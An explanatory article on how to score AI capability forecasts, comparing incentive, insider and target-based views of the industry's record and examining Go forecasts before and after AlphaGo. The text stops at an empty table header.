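# AI industry capability forecasts that were met on time or early

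## What it means for a forecast to be met early

An AI capability forecast is a public statement about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Such forecasts are as old as the field. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) starts with Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass his test of humanlike conversation about 30% of the time. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that computers would overtake people at chess within ten years. It took forty, according to *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the IBM engineers who built the winning machine.

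Many of the best-known forecasts now come from people who lead or work at AI companies, and critics often accuse them of promising too much too soon. Simon, an academic, made that mistake, but people also make the opposite one. David Levy, a chess master with a long career in computer game-playing, used to say that a program would reach world-champion level at Go, the East Asian board game, in about 2035. By February 2016, he was conceding in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, "I was wrong." A month later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its match against one of the world's best players.

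Judging whether a forecast was met early or late requires reading the forecaster's words carefully, because a loose interpretation can make almost any statement count as a hit or a miss.

### The parts of a dated forecast

A dated forecast states that AI will reach some capability by or around a given time. It has four parts: a speaker, a target (the capability as the speaker worded it), a date and a degree of confidence. For example, in a 2007 article, Hsu of Microsoft Research Asia believed that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. The target and date are explicit, but Hsu expressed confidence more loosely, as someone who "certainly wouldn't bet against it".

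A forecaster is an insider if they work at or lead a company building the systems, and an outsider otherwise. Hsu counts as an insider because the Microsoft lab was starting its own attempt on Go. The distinction matters because insiders see results before anyone else, which should make their forecasts better. But they also have products to sell and investors to impress, which may make their forecasts worse.

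Most disputes over whether a forecast was met start with what exactly it predicted. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* compares precise old forecasts with vague ones. "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" is easy to check, but a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody specified how accurate "reliable" was. AI companies' forecasts fall between the two. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the properties Anthropic listed, among them intellectual ability to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. This is more precise than "human-level AI" alone, though "most disciplines" is still open to interpretation.

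The date a forecast is met also depends on how its target is worded. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, which Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as the first time a program had beaten a professional Go player. It beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, in March 2016. A forecast that a program would beat a professional would therefore have been met five months earlier than a forecast that one would beat the best.

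A forecaster's later summary cannot replace the original forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". He may well be right, but nobody can check this without the dates in his original forecasts.

### Forecast error and lead time

Forecast error is a subtraction:

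forecast error = date reached − date named

A forecast's error is the year the event happened minus the central estimate, which is the date the forecaster thought most likely. If the central estimate was 2024 and the event happened in 2016, the error is 2016 − 2024 = −8 years. The error is negative when AI reached the capability earlier than forecast and positive when it did so later. Simon's chess forecast had an error of 1997 − 1967 = +30 years.

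Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it names, and it limits how early a capability can arrive relative to that date. If a forecast names a date ten years away, the capability can arrive at most ten years early, but it can arrive thirty years late, or never. A forecast for six months ahead can be too cautious by at most six months. A few very late arrivals can therefore outweigh many early ones in a simple average of errors. If the date has passed and the capability still hasn't arrived, the error is still growing and has no final value yet.

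Errors in years make sense only for forecasts of when something will *first* happen. Mullins (2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, treated every forecast in its collection that way. One forecaster had described in 1975 which antennas deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations got those antennas in 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Calling the forecast overcautious would be a misreading, since the forecaster had only described what the stations would have in 1985.

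### Deadlines and central estimates

A forecast can give a deadline, which is the latest date the forecaster expects, or a central estimate, which is the most likely date. Someone who says "within ten years" expects the thing to happen before the tenth year, probably some way before, so arrival in year eight meets the forecast but does not beat it. A forecast is beaten only when it gave a central estimate and AI reached the target clearly before that date. Hsu's ten-year deadline ended in 2017 and AlphaGo arrived in 2016, so the forecast was met, and the error of −1 does not show that Hsu was too cautious.

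A forecaster who is more confident that an event will happen by a deadline usually expects it further ahead of that deadline. Suppose, for simplicity, that the yearly chance of the event stays constant until it happens. The probability that it happens by year *t* is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. Someone who is 90% sure the event will happen within ten years has a λ of (ln 10)/10, about 0.23, and reaches even odds at (ln 2)/λ, or almost exactly three years. Someone who is 75% sure reaches even odds at five years. Real expectations won't follow this curve exactly, but a confident deadline generally implies a much earlier central estimate.

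The VC Corner, a newsletter, quotes Amodei as telling Patel in an interview that he was 90% confident a "country of geniuses in the data center" would exist within ten years. It also reports his hunch of one to three years for most knowledge work. If both came about in 2034, the 90% forecast would have been met on time, while the hunch would have been off by at least five years.

Researchers who compile old forecasts must decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" gives a range or an end-date, and the choice changes their results. Armstrong and Sotala reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to one date each. They judged such phrases case by case and used the midpoint of any range, so reading "within thirty years" as a range made the date fifteen years earlier. The research group AI Impacts later edited the collection down to 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead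 records the year from which each speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median date for the edited set is 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's method and 2037 by AI Impacts' method.

AI Impacts also doubts that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" mean dates fifty years apart. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the preposition, especially in a secondhand account. In Hsu's article, Simon predicts a chess victory "in 10 years", while in Open Philanthropy (2016) he predicts it "within 10 years". The difference hardly matters for a forecast that missed by thirty years, but it can determine whether AI beat or merely met a forecast that came true within a year or two of its date.

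### Forecasts, goals and hedged remarks

A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster believes will happen, and the fair time to score it is after its date. A forecaster listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, had to point out that a prediction for "before Feb 1st 2026", made at about 75% confidence, had not yet expired. Even after the date, one result can't show whether a probability was right. Wharton Leadership Center's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down the Obamacare health law. The court upheld the law and a journalist declared the forecast wrong, although the market had given that outcome one chance in four. Over many forecasts made at 75%, about three quarters should come true. Difficulty also matters, since anyone can build a good record by predicting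 things that were nearly certain to happen.

Some forecasts are goals that the forecaster's own company is working to reach. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented this as an aim, while The Information called it a "very specific prediction". It was probably a bit of both. A company can move staff and computing power towards its goal as the date approaches, or settle for an easier version, so success is better evidence of the company's ability to deliver than of its foresight. A missed goal is also weaker evidence of poor foresight than an ordinary missed forecast, because managers sometimes set goals they only half expect to reach.

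When scoring a goal, it matters whether the company fixed the definition in advance and whether anyone else checked the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI was therefore judging its own work against its own definition.

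A hedged remark names a date without committing to it, using words such as "maybe", "might" or "we may be". Amodei made a forecast and a hedged remark together in March 2025. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that it *might* be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Within the week, a photo caption in Fortune's coverage, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), dropped the "might" and had Amodei saying that AI would write all code by "this time next year".

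Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, argued in a class published by Edge (2015) that prominent pundits learn to appear bold while leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood needed to assess their accuracy. Listeners can then interpret the prediction however they like. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop whose participants put the probability meant by a "fair chance" of success at anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The phrase comes from the US military's assessment of the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. According to Open Philanthropy, its author later said it meant odds of three to one against success.

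No one can simply mark a hedged forecast right or wrong. A fair scorer can treat its date as a rough central estimate, keep it separate from firmer forecasts, and apply the same rule whatever the outcome. In 2014 the Go programmer Rémi Coulom, asked when a machine would win without a handicap, said "I think maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like making predictions. Anyone who counts Coulom's forecast as met early has to score Amodei's by the same rule, even though it said "might".

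### Uniform bias and average bias

In psychology, optimism bias is the habit of overestimating the chance of good events and underestimating the chance of bad ones, a definition that Ethics Unwrapped's *Optimism Bias* takes from the psychologist Tali Sharot. For dated forecasts, the term has a narrower meaning, which is a tendency for forecast errors to be positive, so that promised capabilities arrive late. This meaning applies whether or not the speaker welcomes the capability. An executive who warns that AI will take programmers' jobs by a certain date has made an optimistic forecast in this sense if the date is too early.

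Taken literally, the claim that AI companies always promise too much too soon means that every forecast they make is too optimistic. A single forecast met on time is enough to refute this, and one met early was too pessimistic. The forecast must come from the group the claim is about. Levy's forecast of 2035 refutes the claim that AI forecasts in general are always too optimistic, but Levy was not building AlphaGo, so it does not refute the same claim about insiders.

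Most critics presumably mean something milder, that forecasts are too optimistic *on average*. No single case can refute this, and neither can ten cases if someone picked them because they came out well. Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such selection, with believers listing forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and sceptics listing the embarrassing ones. Testing a claim about the average requires a fair sample that includes misses and forgotten forecasts as well as famous ones. Levy (1997) attempted this kind of assessment for chess after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, reviewing two decades of predictions to see who had come close and by how much.

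Public statements alone are a poor sample of forecasts. AI Impacts compared the dates people had publicly volunteered for human-level AI with the dates similar groups gave in surveys, and the survey dates were later by roughly a decade. The comparison is rough, but the likely reason is that people with startling dates are keener to announce them. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, whatever their views. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do tasks from folding laundry to writing school essays.

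These are some of the dated statements at issue in Go, coding and AI research, together with that survey:

| Field and target | Forecaster | Date named | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go: world-champion level | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Microsoft Research Asia (2007) | By 2017 | March 2016 |
| Go: world-champion level | David Levy, computer-games specialist (before 2016) | About 2035 | March 2016 |
| Go: beating a top player without a handicap | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer (2014) | "Maybe" 2024 | March 2016 |
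| Many separate tasks | 352 AI researchers (2016) | One date per task | Differs by task |
| Coding: AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (March 2025) | June to September 2025 | Disputed |
| General ability: "powerful AI" | Anthropic (March 2025) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI research: automated intern | OpenAI (October 2025) | September 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI's own measurements |
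| AI research: automated researcher | OpenAI (October 2025) | March 2028 | Not yet due |

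## Three views of the industry's record

People disagree about how to read AI companies' forecasts. Some expect the forecasts to run ahead of events because the forecasters gain from excitement (the incentive view). Others say that insiders see progress before anyone else and have often been right, or even too cautious (the insider view). A third group thinks the target matters more than the speaker, and that AI reaches narrow, measurable targets on time or early and broad ones late (the target view). Few people hold only one of these views. Dario Amodei, whose forecasts draw a lot of the criticism, accepts much of the target view, and one of his critics later found his own expectations too cautious.

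### The incentive view

Excitement about AI brings a company investors, recruits and press coverage, and any harm from a wrong forecast comes later. In *Promises are cheap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that technology executives have learned they can make promises without penalty. He attributes Tesla's share price, nearly 400 times earnings at the time, to Elon Musk's mastery of hype, and thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman now "play the same game". He also blames editors for printing predictions without mentioning the speakers' conflicts of interest or how their earlier predictions turned out.

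In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Cal Newport suggests replying "says who?" to the claim that AI agents could replace 80% of a call centre's employees. He no longer has any patience for such claims and has resolved to stop reacting to "hypotheticals propped up by vibes".

After news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor considered whether to defer to industry insiders. They wrote that industry leaders "don’t have a good track record of predicting AI developments", a passage that the blogger jsr6720 quotes with approval in *AI Hype machine*. Their example is Ilya Sutskever. When he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, he had reason to talk up scaling, the practice of building ever larger models on ever more data. He now has the opposite incentive, because he heads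 a startup with far less capital and has to convince investors that it can compete, and he talks about the data running out. So a conflict of interest doesn't always produce optimism bias, although it is always a reason for caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that insiders deserve deference for their technical knowledge. A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, the site where they publish, quotes them as saying that "there is just as much AI expertise in academia as in industry."

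Reputation can offset some of this suspicion. The programmer Simon Willison's note *Politico* (2025) discusses that outlet's interview with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Willison says he tends to ignore statements with so much hype about the future, especially from labs that are "raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". He makes a partial exception for Clark because he admires Clark's long-running newsletter.

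Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. In late 2025 he gave that forecast a chance of about 6%, though he considers systems that capable more likely than not within ten years.

To reach that figure, he first interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do practically all AI research and development without human help, along with most of the scientific research and office work that people can do remotely. The forecast would be false if AI was obviously incapable of these things by the start of July 2027. Working backwards, he reasoned that for powerful AI to exist in March 2027, AI would need to have taken over virtually all research engineering by about December 2026. The trend he trusted most pointed to much less capability by then. It came from METR, a group that tests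 AI systems and measures the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. The trend put that length at about 16 hours by the end of 2026.

Greenblatt also noticed that Anthropic's confidence varied between documents. An essay by Amodei had said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the White House science office said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Yet the company's blog post about the submission cited the essay for a firmer statement, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027. Elsewhere, the submission stated that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which implies high confidence in a date before 2029. Greenblatt treated the forecast as a roughly even chance, so a miss alone would not count for much.

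Greenblatt is more worried about whether Anthropic will admit a miss. When Amodei, its chief executive, said that his forecast about AI-written code had come true at the company, Greenblatt disagreed, and pointed out in a separate Redwood Research post that Amodei had "an incentive to imply AI progress is faster". Anthropic also has a reason to be candid, because its plan for managing catastrophic risks depends partly on outsiders trusting its reports about its models. Greenblatt believes precise statements in the company's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, but discounts Amodei's offhand ones. He also fears that posts like his will lead executives to stop forecasting, and plans to make a point of praising those who make specific short-term predictions.

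### The insider view

In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's victory, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the program had reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". He doesn't name the experts, but David Levy, who gave a date of about 2035, fits the description. Hassabis then discusses AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting proteins' shapes, and a gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He writes that as soon as AlphaGo won, he knew the technology was ready for science.

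Hassabis's account is incomplete evidence of insiders' foresight because he cites no dated forecast that DeepMind made beforehand, and people can easily misremember having expected something once it has happened.

Insiders can see results that nobody else can. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs, and it published some of its own figures. Before June, coding agents (programs that write and run code for a user) had put in less time across its research organisation than people had. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This partly answers Narayanan and colleagues, because a professor may know as much about machine learning as anyone at OpenAI but has no way to observe such a change as it happens.

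Insiders also say they take exponential trends more seriously than other people do. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo, compared talk of an AI bubble in 2025 to early reactions to COVID-19. PPC Land reported his argument that anyone extrapolating the trend could foresee the pandemic's scale, while politicians, journalists and most commentators were slow to recognize it.

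Amodei gave a similar account of his own forecasts in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He told Dwarkesh Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document arguing that computing power, data and training time mattered far more than clever new methods. In 2019, when he first saw models improve steadily with scale, he put the chance that the idea would work at perhaps 50%, which he thought was much higher than anyone else's estimate. He admits he might not have predicted that coding would advance so far ahead of other areas.

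Much of this evidence is public, so any advantage insiders have may come partly from believing it. In the interview that Willison linked to, Clark complained that "people underrate how significant and fast-moving AI progress is". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he later put the odds of AI training its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60%, based mainly on benchmark trends.

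When a forecast seems to have failed, insiders often reply that critics misread it. Amodei told Patel that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about coding. He had forecast the share of lines that AI would write, and they had heard that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He described several stages between the two, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos. A blogger who had saved the forecast to mock a year later gave it some support. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) called the forecast "facile" but conceded that the percentage might well be right. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, put the share at his own company at "pretty much 100%".

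OpenAI's leaders hedged their forecasts from the start. Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have a research intern by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Redwood Research quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying of the company's internal dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Such hedges are honest, but they limit how much credit OpenAI can claim when it meets a date.

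Perhaps the best support for the insider view is how often well-informed outsiders have had to move toward it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes releasing a video on why experts had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later, just after new coding agents had changed many of their minds. He suspects the video was "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would take another decade to work properly, but two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that progress in agentic coding had been "faster than we expected".

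In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. That moved him towards Anthropic's position, but he remained far more cautious than the company, which expected powerful AI by early 2027.

### The target view

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and two partners reviewed how well 421 survey respondents had forecast AI's progress in 2025. The median forecasts were mostly close on benchmark scores, but their accuracy was mixed on AI's risks and wider effects. The organisers had recruited most respondents through a newsletter and posts on X, so the survey is better evidence of which kinds of target people forecast well than of how well industry insiders forecast.

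In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that models "keep getting more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", but become "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". People with short timelines expect AGI soon. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the results largely supported Patel's remark.

Patel's explanation is that jobs consist of many small tasks that depend on local knowledge. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, which is that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training process for each such task in each laboratory, with its own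 way of preparing slides. AI could master a macrophage benchmark on schedule and still be unable to do the biologist's job.

He also thinks that moving the goalposts is sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It can't, so he concluded that his old definition of AGI was too narrow. A forecaster could therefore be right about every intermediate capability and still predict AGI far too early.

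Broad targets are harder to meet because they require more skills to arrive on time. Suppose a target requires ten skills, each with an 80% chance of arriving by the target date. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten arrive in time is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In reality the same advances improve many skills at once, so the probability would be higher, but the target still isn't met until the last skill arrives. Greenblatt expects something like this in AI companies, where a "long tail" of remaining skills could delay full automation after AI can do almost everything else.

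AI also improves fastest where a computer can check its work. A company can let a model attempt a problem many times, test each answer automatically and reinforce whatever led to success. Wiblin says METR and many others have found that the density of such feedback is the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. Greenblatt adds that models can use easy checking while they work, by writing their own tests and fixing the software until it passes. He had expected the tasks AI can manage to be about four times as long for easily checked software that needs no new ideas as for METR's task set. By spring 2026 he thought they were about twenty times as long.

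Amodei grants part of this. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks with checkable results and a little less confident about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. But he already sees skills from the first kind of task carrying over to the second, and is almost sure that AI will be able to do those too.

The two men also disagree about why usefulness lags. Amodei attributes much of the lag to slow adoption, because a large company must get legal approval, change security permissions and reorganise work before it can use even a capable model. Patel calls this "cope". He argues that if models matched skilled workers, companies would take them on faster than new employees, since a model can read a firm's internal messages in minutes. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another cause of delay. Products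 such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their makers can fix them, and people may not want to be test subjects. The cause of the lag affects scoring, because a forecast that named only a capability is wrong if the capability is missing, but not if adoption is merely slow.

Revenue is harder to reconcile with the target view. Epoch AI's respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone, yet they substantially underestimated AI companies' revenue. The reviewer acknowledges that this may count against Patel, because customers' spending suggests that models became useful faster than either camp had predicted. One could reply that revenue is itself a narrow, measurable target, but that would defend only the claim about narrow targets, not the claim that AI becomes useful slowly.

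### Five points of disagreement

The three views lead their holders to expect different answers to five questions:

| Question | Incentive view | Insider view | Target view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose forecast did AI beat? | An outsider's, rarely an executive's | Usually an outsider's, sometimes an insider's own | Anyone's, if the target was narrow |
| How did the forecaster define the target? | Loosely enough to claim success later | Clearly, but critics heard something bigger | Narrowly in the hits, broadly in the misses |
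| Who judged that AI had met it? | The company that benefits | Often the company, because it has the data | Anyone with the scoring rule if it was narrow; nobody decisively if it was broad |
| Which forecasts count? | All of them, including the forgotten misses | All of them, including cautious ones that drew no attention | All of them, sorted by kind of target |
| What is the right comparison? | What actually happened by the date | What outsiders forecast at the time | Other forecasts of the same kind of target |

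An insider's central estimate that AI clearly beat would be the strongest evidence for the insider view, while a set of dates insiders predicted and outsiders correctly called too early would count most against it.

When one company both defines a target and judges whether it was met, the two roles are hard to separate. Anyone could see who had won a Go match, but OpenAI's research intern had to handle well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. Gear Live argues that the company's claim of success depends heavily on those three qualifiers. On the incentive view, they make an easy target sound hard, while on the insider view they are simply what OpenAI meant.

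Both camps choose examples that suit them. Marcus brings up Musk's robotaxis and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, while Hassabis brings up Go, proteins and the Olympiad.

Even a complete list of forecasts would need to be compared with other forecasters' records. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, which checks a prominent AI sceptic's predictions, Dan Luu recalls reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both their reasoning and their results generally wrong. An executive whose forecasts come true a year late could still be more accurate than the futurists, the sceptics or the academics.

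## Go and protein structure

Go and protein structure are the two most famous cases of AI succeeding earlier than predicted. In both, a Google DeepMind system reached its target well before dates that knowledgeable people had given, but nearly all of those people worked outside the company. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, gave one rough date for Go that proved about right. He was confident about protein structure but didn't name a date.

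### Why chess was easier to forecast

David Levy, who expected a world-champion Go program in about 2035, had been very good at forecasting computer chess. In 1968, when he was Scottish champion, he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500, more than half his yearly salary, that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and another that ran for five more years. Soon afterwards he published an article predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year, as Levy noted in HuffPost UK.

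Chess suited this kind of forecast because programs improved steadily as computers got faster. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, explained in IEEE Spectrum that a chess program gained 200 to 300 rating points for each extra ply (a move by one player) it looked ahead. Chess 4.x, a leading program of the late 1970s, played at around 1,500 points on an ordinary computer, and world champions play at about 2,900, a gap of five to seven plies. Anyone who knew how quickly computers were improving could estimate when a machine would search that much deeper, though Hsu later found that better evaluation of positions also helped.

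Go had no such trend to extend. A player has 361 possible first moves, against 20 in chess, so looking ahead to any given depth takes far more computation. Levy also saw an obstacle that chess didn't have, which was that strong Go players often say one side has "better shape" but can't explain this precisely enough for a programmer to use. He didn't see how programs could improve quickly without that knowledge. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from strong players' moves without needing an explanation of them.

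Levy forecast 2035 and the milestone came in 2016, an error of −19 years. He explained that he hadn't allowed for Hassabis, "a genius games player", deciding to work on Go.

### Two forecasts of ten years

In 2007, Hsu forecast that engineers could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years. He wanted to use Deep Blue's brute-force method, which examines practically every line of play to a fixed depth. Deep Blue had searched 200 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as that, that a machine with 480 such chips would be at least 100 times faster again, and that ten more years of progress in chips would make it 100 times faster still. Together, these gains would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. It would also skip clearly bad moves and reuse its conclusions about a battle in one corner of the board whenever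 the same battle came up again.

AlphaGo worked quite differently, as Silver, Huang and colleagues describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. The network then played earlier versions of itself and learned to prefer the moves that won. The team used millions of further games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo explored the moves that the first network favoured. It judged the resulting positions by averaging the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. Programmers call this use of simulated games Monte Carlo tree search.

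AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against the European champion Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu had also speculated, in a quote in Levinovitz's *The Mystery of Go* (2014), that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best human players.

Strictly, Hsu's forecast did not come true, because he wrote that the machine would be "based on the same method" as Deep Blue. It counts as met only if we ignore the method and judge the result by his date. That seems reasonable for a capability forecast, but it makes the success weaker evidence that Hsu understood how Go would be won. His expectation that much faster hardware would help held up best.

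Rémi Coulom made his "maybe ten years" forecast in 2014, after his program Crazy Stone had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a head start of four stones. Others were more pessimistic. Levinovitz thought that another ten years might prove too optimistic, and the director of a documentary about Go called it an open question whether computers would ever succeed. When a blog quoted the article, one reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), but predicted that this wouldn't match the best existing programs. DeepMind later used roughly this approach.

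If Coulom's hedged date counts as a central estimate, his error was −8 years. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away", and cited texts from 2000, 2002 and 2014 in support. But "at least a decade" is a lower limit, and it was correct in 2000 and 2002, since no program beat a professional until 2015. Of the three texts, only the one from 2014 could show that AlphaGo came early. That text is Levinovitz's article, and the date in it is Coulom's.

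Others probably did share his view, since Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that "many" had expected to wait at least ten more years. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who looked into this in early 2016, knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go and had found several less cautious forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best human players in four years, which was a year too soon. Michael Bowling, who had worked on a program that all but solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

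### Hassabis's forecast for 2016

On 19 February 2015, Hassabis gave a talk in Cambridge about DeepMind's work. The audience included Charles Matthews, a strong amateur player who had taught Hassabis Go when Hassabis was a student there. The next day, in *Go and AI*, Matthews (2015) told an online forum of Go players about a surprising announcement that Go would be "a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016".

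Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "solved". In game theory, solving a game means proving what happens when both sides play perfectly, and one member thought that could take 400 years for Go. Another suggested the term "press release solved" for a game an AI merely plays well. Matthews then explained that the wording was his own. He was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue reached in chess, and thought the only clear prediction was of "dramatic progress in level".

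Some members did not believe even the weaker claim. One offered to bet "a few grand" against it. Another wrote that he would be more than surprised if a computer were stronger than the strongest human in 2016, and that anyone who said so did not know what they were talking about.

The doubters had some justification. The public evidence was a paper by researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere about a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time. The member who wanted to bet pointed out that, according to the paper, the program seemed to misjudge which groups of stones were safe. Someone else described how a network like this could choose moves for a Monte Carlo search to explore, and had heard that this might produce a program of professional strength. He called that prospect "a bit of a leap of faith", but DeepMind used a similar design.

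Hassabis had evidence that the forum lacked, since DeepMind, as Matthews had gathered, already had a machine that played at about Matthews's own level, amateur 3 dan. Less than eight months later, between 5 and 9 October, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0. It also won three of five quicker, informal games, but both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits, and an impartial referee oversaw the match. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, calls Lee the world's best player and writes that tens of millions of people watched live.

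If Matthews understood Hassabis correctly, the forecast's error was zero. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make the forecast a year too early. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and in October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had faced. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half of its games against him. The usual rating formula supports this reasoning, because it multiplies odds, and 89 to 11 multiplied by 11 to 89 gives even odds.

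Grace's date adds a year to every error:

| Forecaster | When | Date named | Error if AI arrived in 2016 | Error if AI arrived in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy | After 1994 | About 2035 | −19 | −18 |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | 2017 (deadline) | −1 | 0 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | +1 | +2 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | "Maybe" 2024 | −8 | −7 |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | 2020 (deadline) | −4 | −3 |
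| Demis Hassabis, as Matthews reported him | February 2015 | About 2016 | 0 | +1 |

Whichever date is used, AI clearly beat only two central estimates, Levy's and Coulom's. Levy was an outsider. Coulom is harder to classify, because he had spent years building one of the strongest commercial Go programs and knew the technology as well as almost anyone, but he had no access to DeepMind's results.

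### How much of AlphaGo's jump was hardware

Writing between the two matches, Brundage called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui impressive but thought it less of a jump than the headlines suggested. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while he counted one or two working on Facebook's Go program. The largest version of AlphaGo also used far more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. Rival programs had been improving quickly too, as their programmers added neural networks. He thought AlphaGo should be compared with what others could have achieved using similar staff, data and machines.

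Silver and colleagues published enough results to test the part about machines. They rated programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics processors that run neural networks quickly.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
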